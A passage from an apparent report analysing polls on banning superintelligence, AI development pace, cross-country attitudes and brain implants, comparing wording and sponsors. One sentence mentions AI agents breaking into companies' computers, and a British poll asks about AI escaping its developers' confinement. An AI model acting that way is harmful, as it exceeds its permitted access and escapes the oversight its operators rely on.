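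Pew also found that such respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. Low scorers in Bryson Gillette's survey were unusually young, and 23% were Hispanic. Most of them were no doubt genuine people who knew little about AI, but even a modest number of random answers would pull the group's results towards an even split. Random answers could also distort the share of people who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, which was only 5%. The institute weighted its 2026 poll by how well people did on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. Bryson Gillette mentions no such check in its description of the 2025 survey.

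The groups also differed over who should decide. Respondents as a whole most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by government regulators, independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. Low scorers most often chose the technology companies.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The survey and an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, made up a publicity campaign. The institute released the letter on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially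 all cognitive tasks", which is close to the survey's wording. The press release set a lower bar of outperforming all humans on *most* such tasks.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are pioneers of modern AI, Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers included conservatives such as Bannon among the signatories to appeal to Trump's movement while the White House was trying to reduce limits on AI. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. These people chose to sign, just as readers chose to fill in Tegmark's questionnaire in 2017, so the number doesn't measure public opinion.

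Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that the Statement is easy to sign because it leaves out how a ban would work. By thezvi's account, Ball argued that a real ban would need a global body strong enough to stop everyone, and that such a body would itself be dangerous. He also couldn't see how researchers would show that a system was safe if the ban stopped their work. Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict. thezvi, who signed, thought there must be options between building superintelligence as soon as possible and giving one organisation unchecked power. In thezvi's view, the Statement was meant to make opposition visible before anyone settled the details.

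Ball's objection also applies to the survey. Respondents could choose "only once safe" without being told that enforcing it might require international inspections or delay medicines. Some of the 34% might have answered differently if they had been told, although Americans in the AI Policy Institute's poll still favoured restrictions when the question mentioned falling behind China.

The institute had an obvious interest in the result. It sponsored the survey, organised the Statement and announced both in the same press release, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Transformer, which covered the announcement, disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that nobody developing these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK", but that the institute had asked and people found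 it unacceptable. The survey covered only 2,000 adults in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. However, the institute published Bryson Gillette's full report, including the majorities who saw good reasons to build superhuman AI, and most of the criticisms above rely on numbers from that report.

In February 2026, the institute asked likely voters about a close paraphrase of the Statement, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, while 9% disagreed. This is consistent with the 64% from the autumn, but the two results have the same sponsor, and asking people whether they agree makes them more likely to say yes. Another question in the poll avoided that bias by making voters choose between two visions of AI, and they chose human control by 80% to 10%. However, the human-control vision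 also promised to protect children, privacy and relationships, so a voter who cared only about her children's use of chatbots would have chosen it too.

Under the Statement, the ban would last until there was strong public buy-in, but the signatories don't say how strong. If scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had answered "only once safe" believed them, the 30% who answered "never" would still be opposed.

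## American polls on pausing or banning superintelligence in autumn 2026

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Five days later the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and his former employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that several researchers at leading AI companies supported him, including Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. By mid-September the heads of both companies had called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed the warnings, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could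 destroy humanity* (2026).

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, pause work on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The bill has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, sets an unusually low threshold for superintelligence. It includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would therefore ban even a system that only equalled people at a wide range of mental work. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, only 17% of adults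 said nobody should ever develop AI of roughly that level.

### Seven polls in one month

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill and published the result on 9 September. Politico paid the London company Public First to survey 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults for Reuters over the four days ending 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

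Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to a Korean news report by 최, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, and published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled adults from 24 to 28 September, and the Los Angeles Times reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. At about the same time, Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, questioned 1,000 registered voters, according to Mousicos (2026) in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

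The results of these polls differ greatly, even though most of the sponsors are news organisations or universities, which have less of a stake in the answer than the AI Policy Institute or the Future of Life Institute.

| Pollster | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
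| Public First for Politico | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News and YouGov | What should happen to AI development, with slowing and stopping as separate answers | Slow it down, but don't stop it |
| Ipsos for Reuters | Would slowing down AI development be a good or a bad thing? | 55% good, 13% bad |
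| Quinnipiac | Which of four options comes closest to what American AI companies should do? | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down, 23% one of the other two options or no answer |
| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

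### Why 30% and 68% are compatible

Most of the gap between Quinnipiac's 30% and Data for Progress's 68% probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac let people say that AI companies should slow down, and 47% of adults did. Data for Progress asked only whether people supported or opposed the bill, so those who wanted a slowdown had to decide whether the bill was better than nothing. If all of the 30% who wanted to stop also backed the bill, the other 38 points would have to come from the 47% who wanted to slow down, or about four in five of them. That is plausible, though Quinnipiac interviewed adults and Data for Progress interviewed likely voters.

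The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, asking them to choose between pairs of policies. The institute described a ban on more powerful AI systems in the same words each time and changed only the alternative. The ban lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards but won by 63% to 17% against no regulation. Support for the ban therefore moved by 42 points, slightly more than the gap between Quinnipiac and Data for Progress. The sponsor's position matters little here because both results come from the same survey.

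Asking about a bill can raise support in other ways too. Data for Progress gave people a proposal to agree with, which invites acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a poll puts forward. The proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who wanted only the pause had to accept both or neither. Only 7% didn't pick a side, although few voters can have studied a bill that was at most six days old, so some answers are probably non-attitudes, given without a real opinion. By contrast, The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 22% told Public First they didn't know.

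Voters may also have pictured a narrower ban than the one in the bill. Common Dreams described the bill as targeting programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. According to the official summary, the bill also covers systems that only match human performance, whether or not they can resist being shut down. Some supporters might have hesitated to back this broader ban.

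The promise of safeguards could help explain why the bill got 20 points more support than Politico's pause, but it probably matters less than whether people can choose a milder option. Under the bill, the pause on advanced AI ends once a regulator has written its rules. Public First's question mentioned no end, and anyone who chose its pause also had to accept that AI was already "good enough". Someone hoping for better cancer drugs might not accept that, even if the risks worried them, and the alternative also mentioned AI's benefits. But Quinnipiac's "stop" also had an end, the point at which someone can evaluate the systems' safety, and only 30% chose it.

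The polls also differ in whether they asked about superintelligence or AI in general. Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Opposition to companies building it was ten points higher than support for the pause Public First asked about. The two questions differ in several ways, so the subject may not account for all ten points. But the subject did matter in the 2025 survey, where far more people said "never" to superhuman AI than to expert-level AI.

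People who want AI in general to slow down may not be thinking of superintelligence. Quinnipiac found that 52% of adults worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

AP-NORC's 64% is the easiest figure to misread, because the poll asked about the speed of AI development and not about what anyone should do. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, nevertheless wrote that 70% of people under 30 thought the technology "should be slowed". About four in ten adults in the poll trusted neither party on AI, and they could easily find the pace alarming without wanting Congress to interfere.

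### What holds in every wording

No poll found a majority for carrying on as before. Among the questions about pace, AP-NORC's had the most favourable result for the AI companies, with 35% saying the pace of development was about right or too slow. Public First found 31% in favour of continuing, and at most 23% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose something other than stopping or slowing down. Every pollster found more people for restraint than against it, usually by a wide margin.

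Restraint didn't always have majority support. In Public First's poll, 48% supported a pause, and *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Support for a complete halt was much lower whenever people could choose a milder option, at 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 21% in the AI Policy Institute's. CBS News's respondents also preferred slowing down to stopping.

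Superintelligence is different in that a majority opposed it in September, but neither Data for Progress nor Bryson Gillette let people choose to allow it once it was safe. The 2025 survey did, and slightly more people chose that than "never". Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, but the September results don't show that most Americans would still want one after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

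Support for safety requirements is the most one-sided result. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Reuters/Ipsos respondents chose safe and responsible development over staying ahead of the rest of the world by 73% to 23%. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, in which 76% gave priority to safety and 12% to innovation.

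These majorities are so large partly because the questions are easy to agree with. Hardly anyone opposes safety, and most respondents would notice no harm from a slower AI industry. People also want conflicting things. 최 reported that 81% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% also said it was important to stay competitive with China.

### Has opinion changed since 2023?

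Vox reported that 63% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's September 2023 YouGov poll said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Comparing that with the 68% who backed the Sanders–Casar bill suggests that support for a ban has grown, but comparing it with the 58% who opposed companies building superintelligence in Bryson Gillette's survey suggests that support has fallen.

Both five-point changes exceed their margins of error, which are about 3.8 points for the first comparison and 4.2 for the second, based on the sample sizes and before allowing for weighting. A careless analyst could therefore report both a statistically significant rise and a statistically significant fall over the same three years, but the questions differed. Respondents in 2023 were judging an aim of regulation, while those in 2026 were judging a bill or the conduct of companies.

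Figures on pace are also hard to compare. In July 2023, 72% of voters in another AI Policy Institute poll preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023). By September 2026, only 55% told Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing. Support is unlikely to have dropped by 17 points while AI agents were breaking into companies' computers and the companies' own leaders were asking for a slowdown. The form of the question probably explains the gap, since about a third of Ipsos's respondents were unsure or gave no answer.

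The institute's five questions about China don't show a trend either. Their results and the 73% to 23% result from Ipsos all favoured caution, but that preference could have strengthened or weakened since 2023.

The best evidence of change comes from two similar questions that the institute asked in January 2025 and June 2026. In the first survey, of 1,228 people for Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48% preferred a ban on more powerful AI and 18% preferred no regulation. In the second, the figures were 63% and 17%. Support for the ban rose by 15 points while the share who chose neither fell from 34% to 20%, as one would expect if undecided people had come to favour restriction. The true rise may be much smaller, because the 2026 sample contained only likely voters, who tend to have firmer opinions, and the institute described its 2026 ban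 as temporary, which makes it easier to accept.

In TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, Daniel Colson, who runs the institute, said of a June 2024 poll that the public did not see stopping AI development as an option and wanted a "third way" between a halt and giving the industry free rein. Two years later, the 66% who chose safety standards over a ban still fit that description.

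There is little sign that American opinion on AI changed during 2026. YouGov (2026) found in late May that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September, after a summer of alarming news. Because these were different pollsters, the comparison could hide a modest shift. Quinnipiac repeated a question from March and found little change in the share who expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life, which was 53%. All seven September polls came before the midterm elections of 3 November, so they can't show whether the campaign changed anyone's mind.

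### Party, gender and age

Sanders is well to the left of most Democrats, but 63% of Republicans supported his bill in the Data for Progress poll, along with 72% of Democrats and 70% of independents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the debate doesn't follow the usual left-right divide. On 15 September, Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

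Public First found a wider partisan gap. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% favored a pause and 28% favored continuing. Among Trump voters, the split was 44% to 40%. If Trump voters made up about a third of the sample, the margin of error on that four-point lead is roughly seven points, so the two options were effectively tied. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same survey, adds that nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

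In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. YouGov had found a gap of only five points in May, 71% to 66%. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred a ban to no regulation. Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position after he argued publicly against slowing down. But no pollster here asked both parties the same question before and after he did so, and in *Trump and AI* 73% of Republicans still put safety first, compared with 80% of Democrats.

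Women were more cautious than men in both of Fox News's recent polls on AI. They were more likely to want a careful approach in the December 2025 poll described by Balara, and more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast in Fox News's *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, from early 2026. Zhang and Dafoe also found in 2018 that women were much less supportive than men of human-level AI.

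The results by age are less consistent. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But YouGov found that 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Fox News found both patterns within a few months. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want careful development, but in early 2026 they were less likely to say that the *use* of AI was moving too fast.

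The wording could account for this. Balara reported that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI at least monthly. A student who uses a chatbot for essays may be comfortable with how people use AI but dread what companies will build next. Older voters may also give more weight to competition with China, which the December question mentioned. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because a poll of 1,000 voters contains perhaps 150 people under 30, and the margin of error for that group is eight points.

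### AI as an election issue

Large majorities for caution don't show that voters care much about AI compared with prices, healthcare or immigration. Someone can oppose superintelligence when a pollster asks about it and not consider it when voting. Mousicos suggested a few days before the midterms that fear of AI could influence them, but Bryson Gillette's 58% measures how many people were opposed, not how strongly.

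In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. About half of Public First's respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, while 26% took the warnings as marketing. But on 23 September Sanders was still complaining that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*), which suggests that many candidates were not yet discussing it.

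Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, including majorities of Republicans. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from political groups backed by AI companies or their executives.

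That last figure almost certainly overstates the effect on votes, because the question gave respondents only a reason to dislike an imaginary candidate. In a real election, a Republican in Ohio who disapproved of a candidate's AI money would have to weigh that disapproval against the prospect of electing a Democrat.

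## Opinion on advanced AI outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited, tied with Italians for the highest share in any country, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew asked about AI in general, and few pollsters have asked about superintelligence outside the United States, but the gap is too wide to treat American answers as representative of the world.

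### Worry about AI in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) combines interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States and a survey of 5,023 Americans. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in 10 others, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, so people there could take part without being online. Pew did not survey China.

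| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Had heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 22% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 18% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 17% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

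India's low figure is partly due to the about 26% of Indians who gave no answer, compared with 2% of Americans. Fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI. Among Indians who answered, 26% were more concerned than excited, still half the American share.

Enthusiasm was uncommon everywhere. Excited respondents outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea, but in 15 of the 25 countries the largest group felt both equally. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* therefore goes too far when it describes respondents in all the other countries as more concerned than excited.

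In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The median gives Greece the same weight as India, so it isn't an estimate for the world's population. India has roughly four times as many adults as the United States, so pooling the two countries by population would give about 25% concerned, much closer to the Indian figure than to the American one.

Americans' concern about AI has since stayed about the same. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026).

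Public First, which polled Americans for Politico, also surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported that the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. Many respondents, not only Americans, described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety.

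Brazil was among the most worried countries in Pew's survey and among the most hopeful in Public First's. Both results could be right, since a Brazilian teacher might expect AI to improve hospitals and schools on the whole and still feel more concerned than excited about having it in her daily life. Ranking countries on a single question can therefore be misleading.

### Surveys that miss people offline

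The polling company Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately in its regular AI Monitor survey. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 52% across 30 countries were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53% said these made them nervous, so at least 5% felt both. The 2026 edition covers 32 countries, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and 29% were excited.

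More than 80% of respondents in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which uses Ipsos data. Ipsos surveys people online in most countries, and its respondents in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population. The 80% figure is very unlikely to hold for Indonesia as a whole, where only just over half of the people Pew interviewed in person had heard anything about AI.

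Online samples may also have reversed a result about knowledge of AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. Poushter and colleagues, however, found that people in richer countries had heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between awareness and income per person. The two studies used different samples as well as different questions. An online survey in Nigeria is likely to reach students and office workers in Lagos and will miss most farmers.

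The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more influence over AI, tries to sample the whole world at once. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes seven rounds of questions to more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, who answered through an online system that uses AI and asks for their reasons. A later round, reported in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about sharing the wealth that AI creates.

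A typical round of these surveys includes about 1,000 people from 70 countries, an average of 14 per country. The usual formula gives a margin of error of 26 points for 14 people, which is too large for comparing countries such as Kenya and Japan. The surveys are better suited to estimating a worldwide average, although they exclude the roughly one quarter of the world's people who are offline.

### British polls on superintelligence

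Pollsters in Britain have asked about superintelligence specifically. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Support was 63% for prohibiting AI that could repeatedly improve itself and 75% for prohibiting AI that could break out of the computer system its developers confine it to.

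At least 15% of adults must therefore have supported a ban on AI that could escape, but not one on AI smarter than humans. They seem to have cared more about control of AI than about its intelligence.

ControlAI also reported that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". Someone who wanted companies to build it slowly could have agreed with that. The 60% is closer to an estimate of support for a ban, but "smarter than human" is vague. It could mean a machine slightly better than an average person at most things, or one far beyond any scientist. ControlAI's summary paraphrases the questions, so it doesn't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

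*The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that 87% of respondents would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. ControlAI published the poll alongside a statement by 16 British lawmakers calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI. ControlAI, which sponsored the poll, was campaigning for the policies that respondents favored, as was the Future of Life Institute with its survey in the United States.

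An earlier British poll, by Public First, came from people keener on AI than ControlAI. The report on it, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), has a foreword by an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation who looked forward to "widespread AI deployment". Yet only 21% of British adults thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known that leading AI companies were aiming for it. The low support makes it harder to dismiss ControlAI's result as a product of its sponsor.

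However, a ban on new AI research was the only policy in Public First's survey that more people called a bad idea than a good one. The survey also found that 43% put responsible development first, even if countries like China took the lead, while 39% put Britain's place at the technological frontier first. Americans in the AI Policy Institute's poll were far more willing to risk falling behind China. Britons may care more about keeping up, but the wording could also explain the difference, since the British question presented the frontier as something to aim for.

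### What Swedes expect

In the Public First survey, 47% of British adults thought AI could reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s. Swedes were much more doubtful, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* by the Umeå University sociologists Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025). The researchers invited a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024, first online and then with a paper form for those who had not replied, and 1,026 answered. Polls on superintelligence rarely use probability samples like this one, but the quarter who replied may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

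The survey asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if so, when.

| Development | Expected it at some point | Expected it within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 28% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40% | 20% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 39% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 10% |
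| Computers or robots doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 28% | 13% |

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines to match humans at every job. These answers are compatible, because a machine could outthink everyone and still be bad at a job such as hairdressing. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspected that the very demanding standard of "all types of jobs" made respondents more sceptical, since AI researchers had also given much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks.

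Only 3% of Swedes expected superintelligence "beyond human control" within five years. A year later, 49% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI within five years. Much of the gap must come from the wording of the Swedish question, because a Swede who expected superintelligence to remain under human control would have had to answer no. The Swedish survey also measured only expectations, and someone who thought such machines were inevitable might have wanted to ban them or might have looked forward to them.

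### Optimists, ambivalents and sceptics in Sweden

Fors Connolly and colleagues then grouped respondents by outlook, using latent class analysis. This method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of saying yes to each question. It treats answers within a group as independent, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities of each one. A computer searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best fit the actual answers. The researchers used five of the six questions, leaving out the one about jobs.

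The three groups were optimists (47%), ambivalents (42%) and sceptics (11%). Nearly all optimists expected medical breakthroughs and 60% expected better living standards, while only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Among ambivalents, 81% expected medical breakthroughs, but 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence and about 70% expected mass unemployment. Sceptics expected few benefits or harms, and none thought AI would improve living standards.

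A woman who expects both benefits and none of the three harms is 98% likely to be an optimist, after allowing for the size of each group. According to the published probabilities, about 35% of optimists would give exactly those answers, compared with 0.8% of ambivalents and no sceptics. People with more mixed answers are harder to place.

The researchers chose the groups' names, and "ambivalent" is a mild name for people who mostly expected AI to damage both jobs and democracy. Choosing the number of groups also took some judgement, since one standard measure of fit was best with three and another with four. Most of the people who feared superintelligence also expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs.

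Swedes with higher education had 1.7 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalents. In American polls, women have been more cautious about AI than men, which would suggest the opposite.

### Why countries differ

One explanation is that people who have seen technology make their country richer may expect AI to do the same, whereas an office worker in Toronto may mainly see a threat to her job. Ipsos found that the countries where people were most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy. This is weak evidence that economic optimism causes the excitement, though, because people who like AI for any reason will probably also expect it to help the economy.

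Pew's figures don't fit the economic explanation well either. Japan's economy has grown slowly for decades, yet people there worry little about AI, while the United States has grown faster than most rich countries and Americans worry the most. Stanford HAI reports that in India, where the economy was growing rapidly, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country.

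Poorer countries also tend to have younger populations, and young people are less worried about AI in most places. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *Concern and excitement about AI* that 59% of people aged 50 and over in Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Gillespie and colleagues found that people in emerging economies were more positive even after accounting for age and education.

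Trust in government fits the pattern somewhat better. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, as did 74% of Indonesians and 72% of Israelis, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Worry about AI was lower in India, Indonesia and Israel than in the United States and Greece. But enthusiasm for AI could be what raises trust, since enthusiastic people may see less for a government to get wrong. Trust also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI.

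Exposure to AI explains differences between individuals better than differences between countries. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Across Pew's 25 countries, concern tended to be higher where more people had heard a lot about AI, but the correlation was only about +0.36, which is weak enough to be chance. People who have heard a lot about AI also tend to be young, educated and often online, and those traits may explain their enthusiasm.

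Some of the differences may come from how people answer surveys. Seth (2024), in *Public Perception of AI*, reported on a poll that the manufacturer 3M commissioned in ten countries in the winter of 2023–24, with 1,000 adults in each. People in China, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea were the most likely to agree that AI was a tool for solving problems, and also that they worried about losing their jobs to it. In China, 89% called AI a tool for solving problems and 90% wanted heavy regulation. They may have had both strong hopes and strong fears, but a tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of content would produce the same pattern. Selective quotation of the poll could make the Chinese seem either delighted or alarmed.

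Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, can't explain Pew's results, because Pew asked people to choose from three options. A preference for the middle option could have lowered the share of South Koreans who said they were more concerned than excited, since 61% chose "equally concerned and excited". But most South Koreans who took a side were more excited than concerned, while among Americans who took a side, the concerned outnumbered the excited by five to one.

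### Where pollsters have not asked about superintelligence

There appears to be no national poll from China, India, Indonesia, Japan or any country in Africa or Latin America on whether anyone should build superintelligence. One may exist in a language or archive that English-speaking researchers have missed. The United States, Britain and Sweden together have about 5% of the world's population, and the Swedish survey had no question about what people wanted.

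Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, has questions about general feelings towards AI from 37 countries, about concern over superintelligence and loss of control from ten, and about banning superintelligence from only one. These counts are rough because the database is incomplete. Polls had covered such bans in both the United States and Britain by January 2025. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI* also concentrates on North America and Europe, and its authors warn against applying their findings elsewhere.

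Polling on human enhancement and settling space is also patchy outside the United States, although researchers have asked about enhancement in Dubai and about space in Britain and Australia. For the American debate, the most important gap is the lack of a Chinese poll on superintelligence. Pollsters don't seem to have asked people in China whether they want an AI race, though they have repeatedly asked Americans whether they would accept falling behind China.

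## Brain implants and other enhancements

Most Americans say they would refuse a brain chip that made them think faster, but most would favour a chip for someone who is paralysed. The evidence comes mainly from two surveys by the Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy. Both asked mainly about enhancing healthy people rather than treating illness.

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) is based on a survey of 4,726 adults, who answered online or by mail in March 2016. Pew gave a margin of error of 2.2 points. The formula for a simple random sample gives 1.4, so Pew evidently allowed for weighting. The second survey was conducted from 1 to 7 November 2021, according to Pew's *Computer chips in human brains*, though it is usually dated 2022, when Pew published it. Its 10,260 respondents came from Pew's own panel,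 a probability sample.

In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, people read that doctors might one day implant a small chip in the brain. They also read that developers were working on such devices for people with an illness or disability, and that healthy people might later use them for "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". According to Pew's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants*, 69% were worried about this and 34% were enthusiastic. Pew asked about worry and enthusiasm separately, and 20% felt both. While 32% would want the chip themselves, 66% would not. Pew reported later that year that 54% expected chips in people's bodies to become routine, so at least 22% expected this but did not want a chip in their own brain.

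### Did Americans turn against brain chips?

By November 2021, the share who would not want a chip had risen to 78%, and the share who would had fallen to 20%.

| | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want a brain chip | 32% | 20% |
| Brain chips are "meddling with nature" | 51% | 63% |
| Chips would make people more productive at work | 55% | 62% |
| Chips would lead to new innovation | 51% | 59% |
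| Would want gene editing to protect their own baby from disease | 48% | 48% |

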